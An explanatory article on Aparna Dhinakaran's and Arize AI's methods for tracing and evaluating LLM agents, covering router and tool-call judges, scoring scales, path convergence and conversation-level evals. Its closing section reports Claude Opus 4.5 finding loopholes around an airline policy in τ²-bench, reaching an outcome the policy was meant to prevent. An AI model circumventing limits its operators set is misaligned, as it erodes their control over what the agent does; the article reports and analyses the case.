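# Aparna Dhinakaran on evaluating and observing LLM agents

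## Who Dhinakaran is, and why she says agents are hard to make reliable (2024)

Aparna Dhinakaran is a co-founder and the chief product officer of Arize AI, a San Francisco company whose software records what AI applications do and helps engineers test them. Since 2024 she has argued, in articles and conference talks, that people who build AI agents must test each step an agent takes as well as its final answer. An agent is software in which a language model decides, over several steps, what to do next and which tools to use. According to *Aparna Dhinakaran*, a speaker profile from the AI Engineer conference series, she was an engineer at Uber from 2016 to 2019, working on the internal platform for running models, where troubleshooting took dashboards, scripts and a lot of manual investigation. She founded Arize with Jason Lopatecki in 2020, and in 2023 the company launched Phoenix, its freely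 available software for tracing and evaluating AI applications. On 13 August 2026, Dynatrace, a Boston company that sells monitoring software, announced that it had agreed to buy Arize for $915 million, about $815 million of it in cash (Dynatrace, 2026). Daws (2026), in *Dynatrace completes Arize acquisition for AI observability*, reported on 2 October that the purchase was complete.

Dhinakaran sells the tools she recommends. She ended *Break It 'Til You Make It*, a 2025 talk, by pointing her audience to Phoenix and to Arize AX, Arize's platform for businesses. Arize charges for recording and scoring agents' steps, so it benefits if developers believe that every step needs both. People outside Arize make parts of the same argument, so it doesn't rest on her word alone. But she bases her remarks about what "a lot of teams" do on her contact with customers, and she rarely gives numbers for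 them.

### The parts of an agent

Much of Dhinakaran's vocabulary appears in a series of articles on agents that she co-authored for Arize in 2024, after the company had built an assistant, Copilot, into its product. In them, a router chooses the agent's next step. Skills are blocks of logic that the router can call, made of model calls, requests to other systems or ordinary code. Memory holds what has happened so far, so that later steps can use earlier results and the user doesn't have to repeat anything.

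For example, when a customer asks an online shop where a parcel is, the router picks the skill for checking a shipment. That skill extracts the order number from the message, builds and sends a request to the shop's order system, parses the reply and writes an answer. A language model might extract the order number and write the answer, while plain code does the rest.

Routers commonly work by function calling. The developer gives the model a list of functions, describing each one and the values it needs. The model replies with the name of one function and the values to run it with, and the surrounding program runs it. Most popular models could already do this in 2024, so a developer could set up a router quickly. Dhinakaran and her colleagues warned that this ease was deceptive, because the router is often the part of an agent that needs the most improvement.

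### Model evals and task evals

An eval is a test that scores some part of what an AI system did. People use the word for both model evaluations and task evaluations. Dhinakaran was already distinguishing the two on 31 January 2024, when she told Arize's users about a thread of hers in *Understanding LLM Model vs Task Evaluations*. Ilya Reznick and a co-author explained the difference in an article for Arize.

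A model eval measures which model is better in general by giving every model the same set of varied questions. In HellaSwag, a well-known example, the model must pick the one sensible continuation of a short passage from several plausible ones. A task eval measures whether a particular application does its job by applying the same question to different data. For example, a developer might check each of hundreds of chatbot conversations for anything the bot made up. Reznick and the co-author compare a generally fit person with a sumo wrestler to show that general fitness, though real, isn't enough to win a sumo match. A developer chooses a model once or rarely, but has to keep checking the application for as long as it runs.

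An LLM judge, which is a language model prompted with the material to grade, the criterion and the permitted answers, usually answers the fixed question. Reznick and the co-author advise developers to test a judge before relying on it, using a "golden dataset" of dozens to hundreds of examples that people have carefully labelled. Accuracy is a poor measure of a judge. If 5 answers in 100 contain an invention, a judge that passes everything is 95% accurate but catches none of the bad answers. Precision, the share of flagged answers that deserved the flag, and recall, the share of bad answers that the judge flagged, reveal this failure.

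*What are AI Evals?*, a practitioner's guide on hamel.dev, makes the same distinction as Arize, under the names "model benchmarks" and "product evals".

Reznick describes a task eval as grading the output of the application as a whole. In the conference talk *LLM Evals That Work IRL*, Dhinakaran (2024) also graded decisions inside the application, starting with the router's. In her view, an engineer who sees only a low grade on the final answer knows that something failed but has to guess which decision was at fault.

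### Fewer paths

By 2024 Dhinakaran and her colleagues considered the first generation of agents a disappointment. These were mainly ReAct ("reason, act") agents, in which the model reasons about the task, takes an action, reads the result and repeats, with few limits on what it may try. They complained that heavy abstraction made such agents hard to use and that, after all the promises, the agents "turned out to not do much of anything". Their evidence is that very few agents had caught on with consumers or companies, but they name no agent and report no success rate.

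They instead favoured agents with a smaller "solution space", meaning fewer things the agent could do at any point. The developer lays out the possible paths beforehand, and the model chooses among them. The simplest such design is a single router with a set of functions. They believed the most common design among advanced teams with agents in production replaced those functions with skills, each of which may chain several model calls and searches. In more elaborate versions, the skills also read a shared state, and control repeatedly returns to the router, which has more information for each new decision.

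They also proposed a test for whether a developer needs an agent. The application should process incoming data in repeated rounds, change course based on what it has already done, and have a set of possible actions it can take in more than one order.

They said even the constrained agents had three weaknesses. First, the agents were bad at long-term planning. They broke large tasks down poorly, got stuck in loops and lost track of the goal until a person corrected them. Second, they gave inconsistent results and cost more to run when they had too many possible actions. Third, they made tool calls with missing or badly structured values and could not easily recover from these errors.

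The proposed remedies mostly restrict what the model can decide. Developers should map the possible actions and outcomes in advance, write business rules into the agent's guidance, state what each action is for, and standardise the process so the agent handles similar tasks in similar ways. Where possible, they should also replace the model that routes requests with ordinary code. A code router is easy to test because it behaves the same way every time, but it handles only the requests its author foresaw. The agent therefore becomes more reliable but loses some of the flexibility that led people to want an agent.

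Dhinakaran and her colleagues complain that agents can't recover from a bad tool call, but all five remedies in the list aim to prevent mistakes, and none gives a running agent a way to notice a mistake and try again.

### One agent, built three times

In *Comparing Agent Frameworks*, Gilhuly and Dhinakaran (2024) tried out tools for building these designs. They built the same chatbot three times, once in plain code and once in each of two frameworks, which are libraries that supply ready-made structure for an agent. In LangGraph, the developer lays out the agent as a graph of steps and connections, while in LlamaIndex Workflows, steps start one another by sending events. The chatbot answered questions about Phoenix from its documentation, wrote SQL queries to fetch recorded data, and analysed that data.

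Plain code was the simplest to implement, but the router model kept writing SQL itself instead of passing the job to the SQL skill, and stopping it took many rounds of prompt changes. LangGraph had the clearest structure but was the hardest to debug. One mismatch between the existing skills and the format LangGraph expected took hours to find because the error message named the wrong parameter. Workflows accepted the existing skills unchanged and fell between the other two. Gilhuly and Dhinakaran concluded that developers already using LangChain or LlamaIndex, the larger libraries behind the two frameworks, should first consider the matching framework, and that plain code would remain attractive to anyone disciplined enough to document it.

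This comparison records developer effort on one small project. Gilhuly and Dhinakaran did not measure how often each version answered correctly, how fast it ran or what it cost. LangGraph was also at a disadvantage because they had written the skills for the plain-code version and then had to convert them. The most important detail for reliability is that the router wrote its own SQL, because the model chose the wrong step and a tidier framework would not have prevented that.

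### Why early mistakes spoil later steps

Dhinakaran makes the compounding argument through examples rather than arithmetic. In *LLM Evals That Work IRL*, she describes a shopper who asks about buying a new Kindle. If the router sends the request to customer support, the application has made a serious mistake before it starts writing its answer. She also showed a recorded request in which a customer asked about promotions on a Samsung phone. The application had a function for promotions, but the router called product search. Every later step could then run correctly and the application would still answer a question the customer hadn't asked. In *Ensure AI Agents Work*, Dhinakaran (2025) made the more general point that an agent can go wrong at every step, and that the router's choice matters because it commits the agent to one skill's path.

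Jackson and Khan of the Vector Institute describe a purer case. An agent was comparing groups of data with a t-test, a standard check on whether two averages differ by more than chance. It had fetched each group's average and spread but not the number of records, so it used five, the number of boroughs in the data. The code ran without error, and the agent reported the result with full confidence. The result was worthless because the test statistic grows with the square root of the group size. If each group had held 500 records, using five would have made the statistic ten times too small.

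Others have calculated how errors in individual steps reduce an agent's overall reliability. If each step succeeds with probability p and steps fail independently, all n steps succeed with probability pⁿ. Chaney (2026), in *Why AI Agents Fail in Production and How to Build Reliable Ones*, quotes Suman Debnath of the computing company Crusoe, who calculates that an agent with a 10% error rate per step has a 48% chance of completing seven steps without error. At 95% success per step, a twenty-step task succeeds 36% of the time.

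In that calculation, any mistake makes the task fail. If the agent instead corrects 80% of its mistakes, the chance of an uncorrected mistake falls from 5% to 1% per step, and the twenty-step task succeeds 82% of the time.

| Steps | 95% per step, no repair | 95% per step, 80% of slips repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 95% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% |
| 50 | 8% | 61% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% |

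An agent that corrects 80% of its mistakes can take about five times as many steps with the same chance of success. The 80% is only an illustration, but correcting mistakes at that rate would help far more than the remedies of 2024, which did not include this. Handing five of the twenty steps to code that never fails, for example, raises the success rate from 36% to 46%.

The 36% figure also assumes that steps fail independently, which is doubtful because errors may cluster. If an agent failed at every step of 5% of its tasks and at no step of the others, each step would still succeed 95% of the time on average, but the agent would complete 95% of its twenty-step tasks, not 36%. Clustering also weakens a popular remedy, which is to have several runs of a model vote on an answer. Voting helps only to the extent that the runs make different mistakes. An engineer's blog post, tianpan.co's *The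 Compound Accuracy Problem* (2026), gives the same warning about voting and adds that the first and last steps cause a disproportionate share of failures. The point about first steps fits Dhinakaran's emphasis on the router.

The same post describes errors as "sticky": a plausible wrong output at one step becomes the input of the next, and nothing flags it. In the formula, p therefore has to be the success rate of steps that received correct input. Suppose an engineer instead counts all the steps in all the records and finds 95% of them correct, and every step after a slip is wrong because of that slip. Then only about one in 200 steps with correct input goes wrong, and roughly 91% of twenty-step tasks succeed. A figure of 95% per step can therefore describe a poor agent or a fairly good one, depending on whether the engineer has separated original mistakes from inherited ones.

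How much an agent can repair depends on the kind of error it makes. Debnath recommends saving progress at checkpoints, so that an agent can resume after a failure, and retrying steps that fail intermittently. Both work when the failure is detectable, such as when a request times out or a function rejects a malformed call. Neither would have helped the agent with five boroughs, because its error didn't cause any step to fail. The compounding argument is strongest for silent errors like that one, which checking the individual step might catch.

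### Agents since 2024

Gilhuly and Dhinakaran used GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, and had no access to agents that could finish a day's worth of software work. By late 2026, agents often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and Debnath speaks of workflows with hundreds of actions. If an agent got each step right 95% of the time and repaired no mistakes, it would complete a 200-step task less than once in 25,000 attempts. To complete that task even half the time, it could leave an unrepaired mistake in no more than about one step in 290. Today's agents must therefore make mistakes much less often than in the usual 95% example, repair nearly all of them, or both. Programming is well suited to repair because compiler errors and failing tests reveal many mistakes immediately.

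The preference for narrow paths has held up only in part. In 2024 Dhinakaran and her colleagues defined an agent as software that strings together several steps, including model calls, and they allowed plain code to do the routing. Arize's current guide, *What are AI agents?*, last updated in August 2026, defines an agent as a system that uses a model to choose an action, carries it out through tools, observes the result and repeats until it reaches a goal or a stopping condition. This is roughly the ReAct loop. If such a loop now works, the first generation of agents probably failed more because of their models than because of their design. In Debnath's experience with companies using Amazon's AI services, however, the model performed well, but the surrounding system lacked error handling and a reliable way to track its state. Both views could be right if weak models were the main obstacle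 in 2024 and weak engineering became a larger share of the problem once the models improved.

Some of the faults seen with older models persist with newer ones. Copilot became Alyx in July 2025, and as its memory grew longer it could still lose context, fail to detect that it had finished, or call the same tool repeatedly, according to AI Engineer's profile of Dhinakaran. A repeated tool call may not change the final answer, so an engineer who reads only the answers could miss it.

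## Tracing an agent and testing its router, function calls and skills (2024 to March 2025)

To grade each of an agent's steps, an engineer first needs a record of them. A trace records everything the agent did to answer one request. It consists of spans, each of which records one step, such as a model call or a tool call. Spans nest, so a tool's span contains the spans for whatever that tool did, and a root span, running from the request to the answer, contains all the others.

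Datadog, another company that sells monitoring software, records each span's name, start time, duration and any error, along with the step's inputs and outputs, the model's settings and the number of tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes). Arize also gives each span a kind. Its *OpenInference Span Kinds* lists eleven, including agent, LLM, tool and retriever. An engineer can use these kinds to find every model call in thousands of traces with one query.

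Arize's documentation includes a small agent that answers questions about shop sales. If a user asks which store sold the most, the agent should look up the sales and then analyse them. Its spans would nest roughly like this:

- Agent run
  - Router call
    - Model call that picks the lookup tool
    - Lookup tool
      - Model call that writes the SQL
      - Database query
  - Router call
    - Model call that picks the analysis tool
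    - Analysis tool
      - Model call that analyses the sales
  - Router call
    - Model call that writes the final answer

Each router span includes the tool it called, so a router span may be slow because of a database query, even if the routing decision was quick. An engineer who filters only for failed steps would miss two kinds of error. The lookup tool in this example catches any database error and returns the message as ordinary text, so it seems to have finished normally. The charting tool falls back to a line chart by date if it can't read the chart settings.

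Companies use these terms differently. The guide on hamel.dev uses "trace" for a whole session with several user messages, so a failure rate "per trace" in one product may not be comparable with one in another.

### A question about latency

At the AI Engineer Summit in February 2025, Dhinakaran opened the trace of an agent responding to a user's question, "What trends do you see in my trace latency?" The user wanted to know what was slowing an application down. The router called a tool that ran an SQL query to collect the application's traces. Control then returned to the router, which passed the traces to a data-analysis skill.

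The router therefore made at least two decisions in answering one question, each with different information. Giving the router only the user's question tests its decision to fetch data. To test its decision to analyse the data, an engineer has to give it everything it had at that point, including the query result. The trace already holds that input, so the engineer can replay the decision without rerunning the whole agent.

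### The right skill and the right arguments

For each of the router's decisions, Dhinakaran checks whether it chose the right skill and whether it passed that skill the right arguments, meaning the values the skill needs. In her shopping example, a customer asks for leggings, and the router should send the request to product search rather than to customer service or the discounts skill. The router can also choose product search correctly but leave out the material the customer asked for or pass the wrong price range.

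The two errors have different fixes. When the router picks the wrong skill, the engineer might rewrite the descriptions so that the model can tell the skills apart. When it drops the price range, the descriptions may be fine, and the engineer should check how the search function defines its arguments.

Arize's *Agent Evaluation* has a case that is harder to grade. A user writes, "Help me find a flight from SF on 5/15." The router correctly calls the flight search and fills in the right date and departure city, but it leaves out the destination, which the search needs. The user never named a destination, so the router should have asked for one. Inventing one would have been worse than leaving it blank.

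Arize therefore recommends testing how a router handles missing information, as well as its choice of function and arguments. Some routers can ask for missing information, such as a destination, only if the developer has supplied a function for asking questions. This is true of the support agent in Arize's example, because the developer requires the model to return a function call every time.

### The function-calling judge

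Phoenix originally graded both parts of the router's decision with a single LLM judge. Arize's *Agent Function Calling Eval* includes the judge's prompt. The judge receives the user's question, the router's tool call and the definitions of all available tools. It answers "correct" if the tool would answer the question, the call would run, and the call's values come from the question. It answers "incorrect" if the tool is wrong, a value is in the wrong format, or the call contains information that isn't in the question.

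The engineer can't tell from one label which of the two kinds of error occurred. Arize also offered a version that grades only the arguments, with a third label, "not-applicable", for replies that contain no function call. Arize now marks the combined judge as legacy and recommends two separate judges, one for the choice of tool and one for the call.

The rule about outside information needs care in an agent with several steps. In the latency example, the analysis skill correctly received traces from the SQL query, not from the user. A judge given only the user's words could mark that call as wrong. Arize's instructions avoid this by putting all the messages the router received in the "question" field.

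Developers can also fill a field with the wrong data. In *Mistake in the Lab 3*, a forum thread about a DeepLearning.AI course on evaluating agents, a learner noticed that the exercise gave the judge the list of available tools instead of the tool the router chose. Another participant had found the same mistake. A judge can still label every row when this happens, but none of the labels would describe the router's choice.

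In 2024 Dhinakaran called explanations the most useful part of an eval for teams with applications in production. In her example, the judge's explanation for the misrouted Samsung request identified a promotions function as a better choice than product search. An engineer who reads this knows to look at the router and the description of the promotions function. The engineer can then save the request in a test dataset, change the description, and rerun the saved cases.

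The combined judge's printed prompt allows only a one-word reply, while Arize's newer judges return a label and an explanation. The explanation can be wrong, since a model writes it too, but it gives an engineer reasoning to check against the trace, which a bare "incorrect" does not.

### When code can do the checking

If the engineer already knows the right call, ordinary code can compare it with the one the router made. For the Samsung request, this check would show that the argument (the phone) was right and the function was wrong. It costs almost nothing to run and gives the same result every time. Arize recommends it for labelled data, calling it "even more accurate" than a judge.

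That holds only if the expected answers are right, and in Arize's own example some are wrong. Four of the ten questions in its test of the shop-sales router ask for a chart. The expected answer for each includes a tool for running Python code, which the developer has disabled, so the router can't pass those questions.

The same example tests the SQL tool against "expected" results that the tool itself produced earlier. Arize says a developer should replace these with answers from people. Until then, the test checks whether the tool reproduces its earlier results. The comparison also keeps only the digits in each result and runs them together, so "12 and 3" would match "1 and 23".

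Exact comparison works well for tool names, order numbers and dates in a fixed format, but poorly for free text. For example, it would mark "CDG Airport" and "Charles De Gaulle Airport" as a mismatch, although they are the same place. In a later tutorial, Arize therefore used an LLM judge even though it had the expected answers. The tutorial tests a travel assistant with six tools on 30 requests, of which 18 need one tool, 10 need two and 2 need none.

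The judge for tool choice passed every request, but only 36% of the calls matched the expected ones. Arize found three causes:

- The assistant searched for flights in 2023 when the expected year was 2025. Arize added the current year to the assistant's prompt.
- A user asked for hotels near the airport. The assistant searched near "CDG Airport", the expected answer was "Paris", and the judge marked a mismatch. Arize decided that the judge was too strict.
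- A user wanted a hotel for "this weekend", and the assistant guessed the dates because it had no way to look up today's. Arize proposed a new tool that returns the date.

If Arize had looked only at the 36%, it might have spent its time on the assistant's choice of tools, which was already right. The judge for arguments had also failed to flag the wrong year, so Arize gave it the expected year. On the next run, more calls matched the expected answers, but the score for arguments fell slightly because the stricter judge caught errors it had previously missed. A score can therefore drop because the test improved, and an engineer who changes the agent and the judge at the same time can't easily separate the two effects.

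Other companies also evaluate parts of the router's decision separately. LlamaIndex uses code and an LLM judge to score the tool's name, the argument names and the argument values separately. Microsoft offers separate evals for whether an agent understood the user's intent, made the right tool calls and kept to its task.

### Inside a skill

A skill may contain several steps of its own. Dhinakaran's usual example is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, in which an application finds relevant passages and gives them to a model to answer from. The skill converts the question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, looks up passages with similar numbers in a database, and passes them to the model. She asks whether the passages were relevant and whether the answer was correct. The two results together narrow down the fault:

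| Passages | Answer | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | Correct | No fault found |
| Relevant | Wrong | The model's use of the passages |
| Irrelevant | Wrong | The search, before anything else |
| Irrelevant | Correct | The search, because the model probably answered from what it already knew |

An engineer who grades only answers would never look at the last row. The kind of skill it describes may answer common-knowledge questions well but fail when a customer asks about something that appears only in the company's documents.

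Other skills allow more direct tests. An engineer can run generated SQL and compare the result with a known answer, or run generated code to see whether it crashes. Code that runs may still draw the wrong chart, so checking for crashes catches only some errors.

Arize recommends judging skills "in a vacuum", assuming that the router chose the right skill and passed it the right values. A product search skill therefore passes if it finds good matches for the query it received, even if the customer had asked about promotions. This separates the skill's mistakes from the router's, and estimates of an agent's overall reliability depend on that distinction. Because every skill can pass while the customer gets a useless answer, Dhinakaran also evaluates the overall response.

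Her scheme leaves a gap between the skill and the final answer, where the agent can misuse a correct result. Arize's *Tool response handling* describes a newer judge for this step. It fails an agent that ignores a tool's result, reverses its meaning, adds facts that aren't in it or converts its numbers wrongly. It also fails an agent that doesn't retry after a temporary error or keeps repeating a failed call. The judge therefore tests whether an agent recovers from mistakes, while Arize's 2024 advice was mostly about preventing them.

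### Three versions of the Copilot router

Dhinakaran's fullest example of improving a router comes from Copilot, Arize's own assistant. She presented it in March 2025 at GTC, a conference run by the chipmaker NVIDIA. The account here comes from an attendee's article, Sandbox Labs AI's *Beyond Hype* (2025), which quotes her. She showed three versions of the prompt for the router that handled searches:

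1. One skill, which searched a single column of the user's data.
2. Four skills, with guidelines on when to use each. Table search looked across several columns, text-to-filter turned a request in plain English into a filter, and an analysis skill looked for patterns. Column search remained.
3. The same four skills and guidelines, with example requests for each.

She said that the router failed to call the right tool about half the time with the one-skill prompt, but by the end called the right one "most of the time". The article doesn't give the number of test requests, a final percentage or a separate result for the version without examples.

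Arize's *Building an AI agent that thrives in the real world* gives the development team's account of what seems to be the same work. The team collected requests that Copilot didn't fully support, which fell into three groups: filters, table searches and analysis. It built a skill for each group, then tested whether the new router chose the right function and passed the right arguments. Arize's *Generative Skills* confirms that the finished product had four search skills. Neither document reports how accurate the router was.

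The new skills probably account for much of the improvement. When a user of the one-skill version asked a question that spanned several columns, the router had no suitable tool to call, and rewording the prompt couldn't have fixed that. The failure rate of about half may therefore mostly reflect how many requests needed a skill that didn't exist yet. The attendee's article credits examples with dramatic improvements, but there is no result for the four-skill prompt without examples, so their contribution is unknown.

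The case is better evidence for reading traces. According to Dhinakaran, the overall label "incorrect" hadn't been enough for the team. The engineers learned which skills to build by sorting the failed requests.

Arize then automated the router and skill tests to run whenever an engineer changes the search code. The change fails if the mean score is below 0.7, but a mean can hide a serious fault. If the test requests were split evenly among the four skills, and the router got every request for one skill wrong and all the others right, the mean would be 0.75 and the change would pass. A separate threshold for each skill would catch this.

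When the team moved Copilot to GPT-4o in 2024, many skills gave odd answers, ignored instructions or stopped working. The engineers had to test every function by hand, which gave the team good reason to want automatic tests.

### Scores out of ten

Dhinakaran prefers judges that return labels such as "correct" and "incorrect" to judges that return numbers. This preference goes back to an experiment whose results Arize was sharing by 19 January 2024. On that date, Jason (2024) recommended classifications to Arize's users in *Challenges with Numeric Eval Scores in LLM Evaluations*.

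Dhinakaran and Evan Jolley described the experiment in an article. They took a correctly spelled passage, misspelled a varying share of its words, and asked a model to score the result from 0 to 10 according to that share, so a text with 30% of its words misspelled should have scored 3. They ran each test several times with GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude and Mistral's smaller model, Mixtral, and reported the median scores.

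GPT-4 gave a score of 10 to every text with at least 10% of its words misspelled. In her 2024 talk, Dhinakaran showed two texts that both scored 10, one with about 11% of its words corrupted and the other with about 80%. Claude's scores varied from run to run and were sometimes between 1 and 4 for a text with 80% errors. Mixtral's scores came closest to rising in a straight line with the share of misspelled words. When the models scored the share of sentences that expressed sadness or frustration instead, GPT-4 again jumped to 10 once the share passed 30% for sadness or 70% for frustration.

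Dhinakaran and Jolley advised against using numeric scores in this way. In the test, a score of 10 from GPT-4 could mean almost anything from a few errors to a ruined text. But the task was to estimate a proportion. A spellchecker and simple division would do that better, and few developers need a judge for it. The article also didn't test whether labels worked better on the same texts. GPT-4's scores give some indirect support for labels, because they reliably separated clean texts from corrupted ones, which is a usable yes-or-no answer.

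Arize repeated the tests on newer models, including GPT-5-nano, and published the results in September 2025 in an article by Dhinakaran and Sri Chavali. According to Plushcap's summary, the newer models were somewhat more consistent, but their scores still clustered in broad bands. Yes-or-no labels and letter grades were more stable and closer to people's judgements, though they missed finer differences.

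Other practitioners reached similar conclusions. Willison (2024) reports that the consultant Hamel Husain warned against 1–5 scores and recommended that an expert give a yes-or-no verdict with a written critique. The grocery delivery company Instacart, quoted in sysdesign-wiki's *Binary vs. graded LLM scoring*, found true-or-false verdicts more consistent than a 1–10 scale for grading its support chatbot.

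Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had twelve graduate students and six models score the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. They checked whether the people's and the models' average scores were equal, because one group can score every item higher than the other and still rank the items identically. Agreement was best on the 0–5 scale and worst on the 0–10 scale, which Dhinakaran and Jolley had used. The choice of scale mattered most for subjective tasks, such as rating the quality of a summary.

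Li and colleagues found a 0–10 scale worse than a 0–100 scale, which contradicts part of Arize's current advice. Arize's *Evaluator Best Practices* says that longer scales are worse, with 1–100 worse than 1–10 and 1–10 worse than 1–5. The study didn't test labels, so it doesn't contradict Arize's main recommendation, but it does show that people and models can agree fairly well on a number if the scale suits the task.

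For finer grades, Arize recommends combining several yes-or-no judgements, noting that five of them give 32 possible combinations. A developer who counts the passes gets only six possible totals, from 0 to 5, but can still see which criteria failed. Pakzad (2026), writing for Langfuse, a competing product, says in *Boolean LLM-as-a-Judge Scores* that true-or-false verdicts suit questions such as whether a request was out of scope, while numbers suit qualities that vary by degree, such as helpfulness.

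Dhinakaran also prefers evals that include an explanation, but Arize now lets developers run some of its evals on a "decision model", which returns a label and the probability of each label without an explanation. The probabilities could help an engineer find the doubtful cases, but the engineer would then have to work out from the trace what went wrong.

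## Judging the whole path and the whole conversation (2025)

In 2025 Dhinakaran extended her argument from single steps to whole conversations and to an agent's trajectory, the full sequence of steps it took. Each step can pass its own check even when the sequence is bad. An agent that looks up the same order three times makes three valid calls when one was enough. A support agent that pays a refund before verifying the customer's identity has used two tools the task needed, but it may have paid a fraudster. According to Arize's *Agent Trajectory Evaluations*, checks on single steps miss costly mistakes that happen between steps, and a poor sequence can waste money or expose users to risk even when the final answer is right.

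### Search answers that were right half the time

At the AI Engineer World's Fair in 2025, Dhinakaran demonstrated her approach on recorded requests to Copilot. She first showed all the paths the agent could take. A planner at the top decided how to handle each request. The tools were below it, and some tools' outputs led to another router that chose the next tool. The view also showed eval results for each path. The agent did well on some kinds of question, but its search answers were right only about half the time.

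She then filtered for the incorrect search answers and opened a trace. Copilot had called the right tool, but the judge for arguments had marked the call as failed because the values didn't fit what the tool required. She also pointed to a failed eval for the order of the tool calls. She did not show a fix, so it isn't clear which of the two faults mattered more.

Dhinakaran gave no sample size, time period or model for the "half" figure. It is compatible with her March statement that the search router called the right tool "most of the time", since a call to the right tool can still contain wrong values.

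A view of all paths helps an engineer decide where to look first, but the path with the worst score isn't always the most urgent. If search handles 5% of requests and fails on half of them, those failures make up 2.5% of all requests. If another path handles 60% of requests and fails on 10% of them, its failures make up 6% of all requests.

### Convergence

Dhinakaran uses "convergence" to mean that an agent reliably finishes the same task in about the same small number of steps. In her February 2025 talk, she described her ideal, a skill that runs hundreds of times and finishes in about five or six steps each time. She also said that the same skill took very different numbers of steps with OpenAI's models and with Anthropic's, but she did not name the models or give the counts.

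Arize turned the idea into a score in its Phoenix cookbook, a set of worked examples. The agent that answers questions about shop sales receives one question in 20 different wordings, such as "What is the mean number of items per sale?" It should take the same path each time. A program records the length of each run and divides the length of the shortest run by it. Arize's *Agent Path Convergence* gives the formula for the overall score:

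convergence = average of (steps in the shortest run ÷ steps in this run)

Suppose five runs take 5, 5, 6, 5 and 9 steps. The ratios are 1, 1, 0.83, 1 and 0.56, and their average is 0.88.

*Adding trajectory evaluations*, a lesson in a DeepLearning.AI course, describes the score as the percentage of runs that take the optimal path, which differs from what the formula calculates. In this example, that percentage is 60%, because three of the five runs took the shortest path. The formula also compares only path lengths, so two runs that call entirely different tools can both score 1.

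The lesson does acknowledge a more serious flaw. The score can't detect a step wasted in every run, because the "optimal" path is only the shortest one the agent took.

| Steps in five runs | Average steps | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 6, 5, 9 | 6.0 | 0.88 |
| 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 9.0 | 1.00 |
| 9, 9, 9, 9, 5 | 8.2 | 0.64 |

An agent that always takes nine steps gets a perfect score, even if five would do. If it then finds a five-step route once, its average path gets shorter but its score drops to 0.64. A developer can avoid this by having a person set the target length. The agent that always takes nine steps would score 0.56 against a target of five.

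Convergence also doesn't measure whether the answer was right. The lesson advises developers to count only completed runs, since a run that crashes after three steps would otherwise become the standard for the others. But a completed run can also be wrong. In the cookbook, if the router requests the lookup and analysis tools at once, it has to write the analysis tool's input before the lookup returns anything. The cookbook measures length in messages, and this faulty run has six, while a correct one has seven. The faulty run would therefore become the "optimal" path, and each correct run would score 0.86.

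Arize now lists the convergence eval among its legacy evals, but counting steps is still useful for controlling cost. According to the DeepLearning.AI lesson, an agent that answers in 6 steps instead of 11 makes fewer model calls, so it costs less and responds faster.

### The order of the tool calls

Dhinakaran also wanted to know whether an agent called its tools in the right order and did so consistently. An agent that calls them in a different order may use more tokens on the same request or give a wrong answer.

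Arize uses an LLM judge to evaluate an agent's path. A program collects the tool calls from a trace in order, with their arguments, and gives them to the judge along with the user's request and the tool definitions. The judge answers "correct" if the calls progress logically, use the right tools and are reasonably efficient. The developer can add a reference path, but doesn't have to.

The judge also has to decide whether the path "achieves the task", which it can't do reliably because it receives the tool calls but not their results. If a search timed out and the agent sensibly tried again, the judge would get two identical calls and might fail the agent for repeating itself. Including the results would help.

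Code can check some rules about order without a judge. If a company requires an identity check before any refund, a few lines of code can search the trace for a refund with no identity check before it. The agent can still do everything else in any order.

### Whole conversations

A trace covers one request, but a conversation usually contains several. Suppose a user tells a travel assistant that they use a wheelchair, and three messages later the assistant recommends a hotel with stairs at the entrance. A judge that reads only the last request may approve the recommendation. Arize calls this a trap because every turn can pass its check while the conversation as a whole fails.

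The remedy is a session eval. The developer gives all the traces from one conversation the same session ID, joins them into a transcript and has a judge read the whole of it. Dhinakaran suggested checking whether the agent:

- used what the user had said earlier
- asked the same question again and again
- kept a consistent tone
- answered all of the user's questions correctly

Arize adds whether the user achieved their goal by the end.

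hamel.dev's *Multi-Turn Chat Evals* recommends a simpler approach. It advises developers to ask one yes-or-no question, whether the conversation achieved its intended outcome, and warns against scoring conversations on many dimensions. A single verdict is easier for people to agree on, and it prevents a pleasant tone from making up for an unsolved problem. Like any overall grade, it leaves the cause unknown, so an engineer could start with the single verdict and use Dhinakaran's questions on the conversations that fail.

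Voice agents need further checks because the user hears audio, while most judges read text. In the systems Dhinakaran described in early 2025, the transcript could arrive after the audio had gone to the user. She recommended testing audio quality, transcription accuracy, whether the agent recognised the user's intent and mood, and whether its tone stayed consistent. If the system transcribes "fifteen" as "fifty", the agent may handle every later step correctly and still answer the wrong request.

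### Should a test prescribe the path?

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from January 2026, warns against requiring tool calls in a set order. Anthropic found such tests too rigid, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers didn't expect. It says it's often better to "grade what the agent produced, not the path it took". This means checking the real final state, so if an agent tells a customer that a flight is booked, the test should look for the reservation in the database.

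Two Google engineers gave similar advice in September. In *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, Mullen and Gunderman (2026) recommend strict checks for simple tasks with one best solution. In their example, an agent asked about the weather fails if it doesn't search the web. For complex tasks, they advise against requiring a rigid sequence of steps and suggest using a judge to decide whether the agent's steps solved the problem safely.

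Anthropic's guide describes a case involving its own model, Claude Opus 4.5. The test was Sierra's τ²-bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers under a company's written policy. A customer wanted to change a basic economy flight, which the airline's policy didn't allow, so the agent could pass only by refusing. However, the policy did let basic economy passengers change cabin, and passengers in higher cabins could change flights. Opus 4.5 therefore proposed upgrading the customer first and then changing the flight, which counted as a failure.

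In *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, Anthropic calls the solution "insightful (and legitimate)", but adds that clever ways around intended limits could count as gaming the rules in other settings. Anthropic is more cautious in the model's system card, a longer technical report, where it writes that the model reached an outcome the policy was designed to prevent. The model also found a second loophole, which was to cancel the booking and make a new one. Both loopholes disappeared when the testers wrote a policy that explicitly ruled out any route to a changed flight. The solution let the customer travel on the day they needed, but an airline might well have considered it a failure.

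The case is also weaker evidence against path checks than it first appears. Opus 4.5 failed because the test required a refusal as the outcome, so the case mainly shows that an expected outcome can be as narrow as an expected path. A person had to read the agent's steps to decide whether it had broken the policy.

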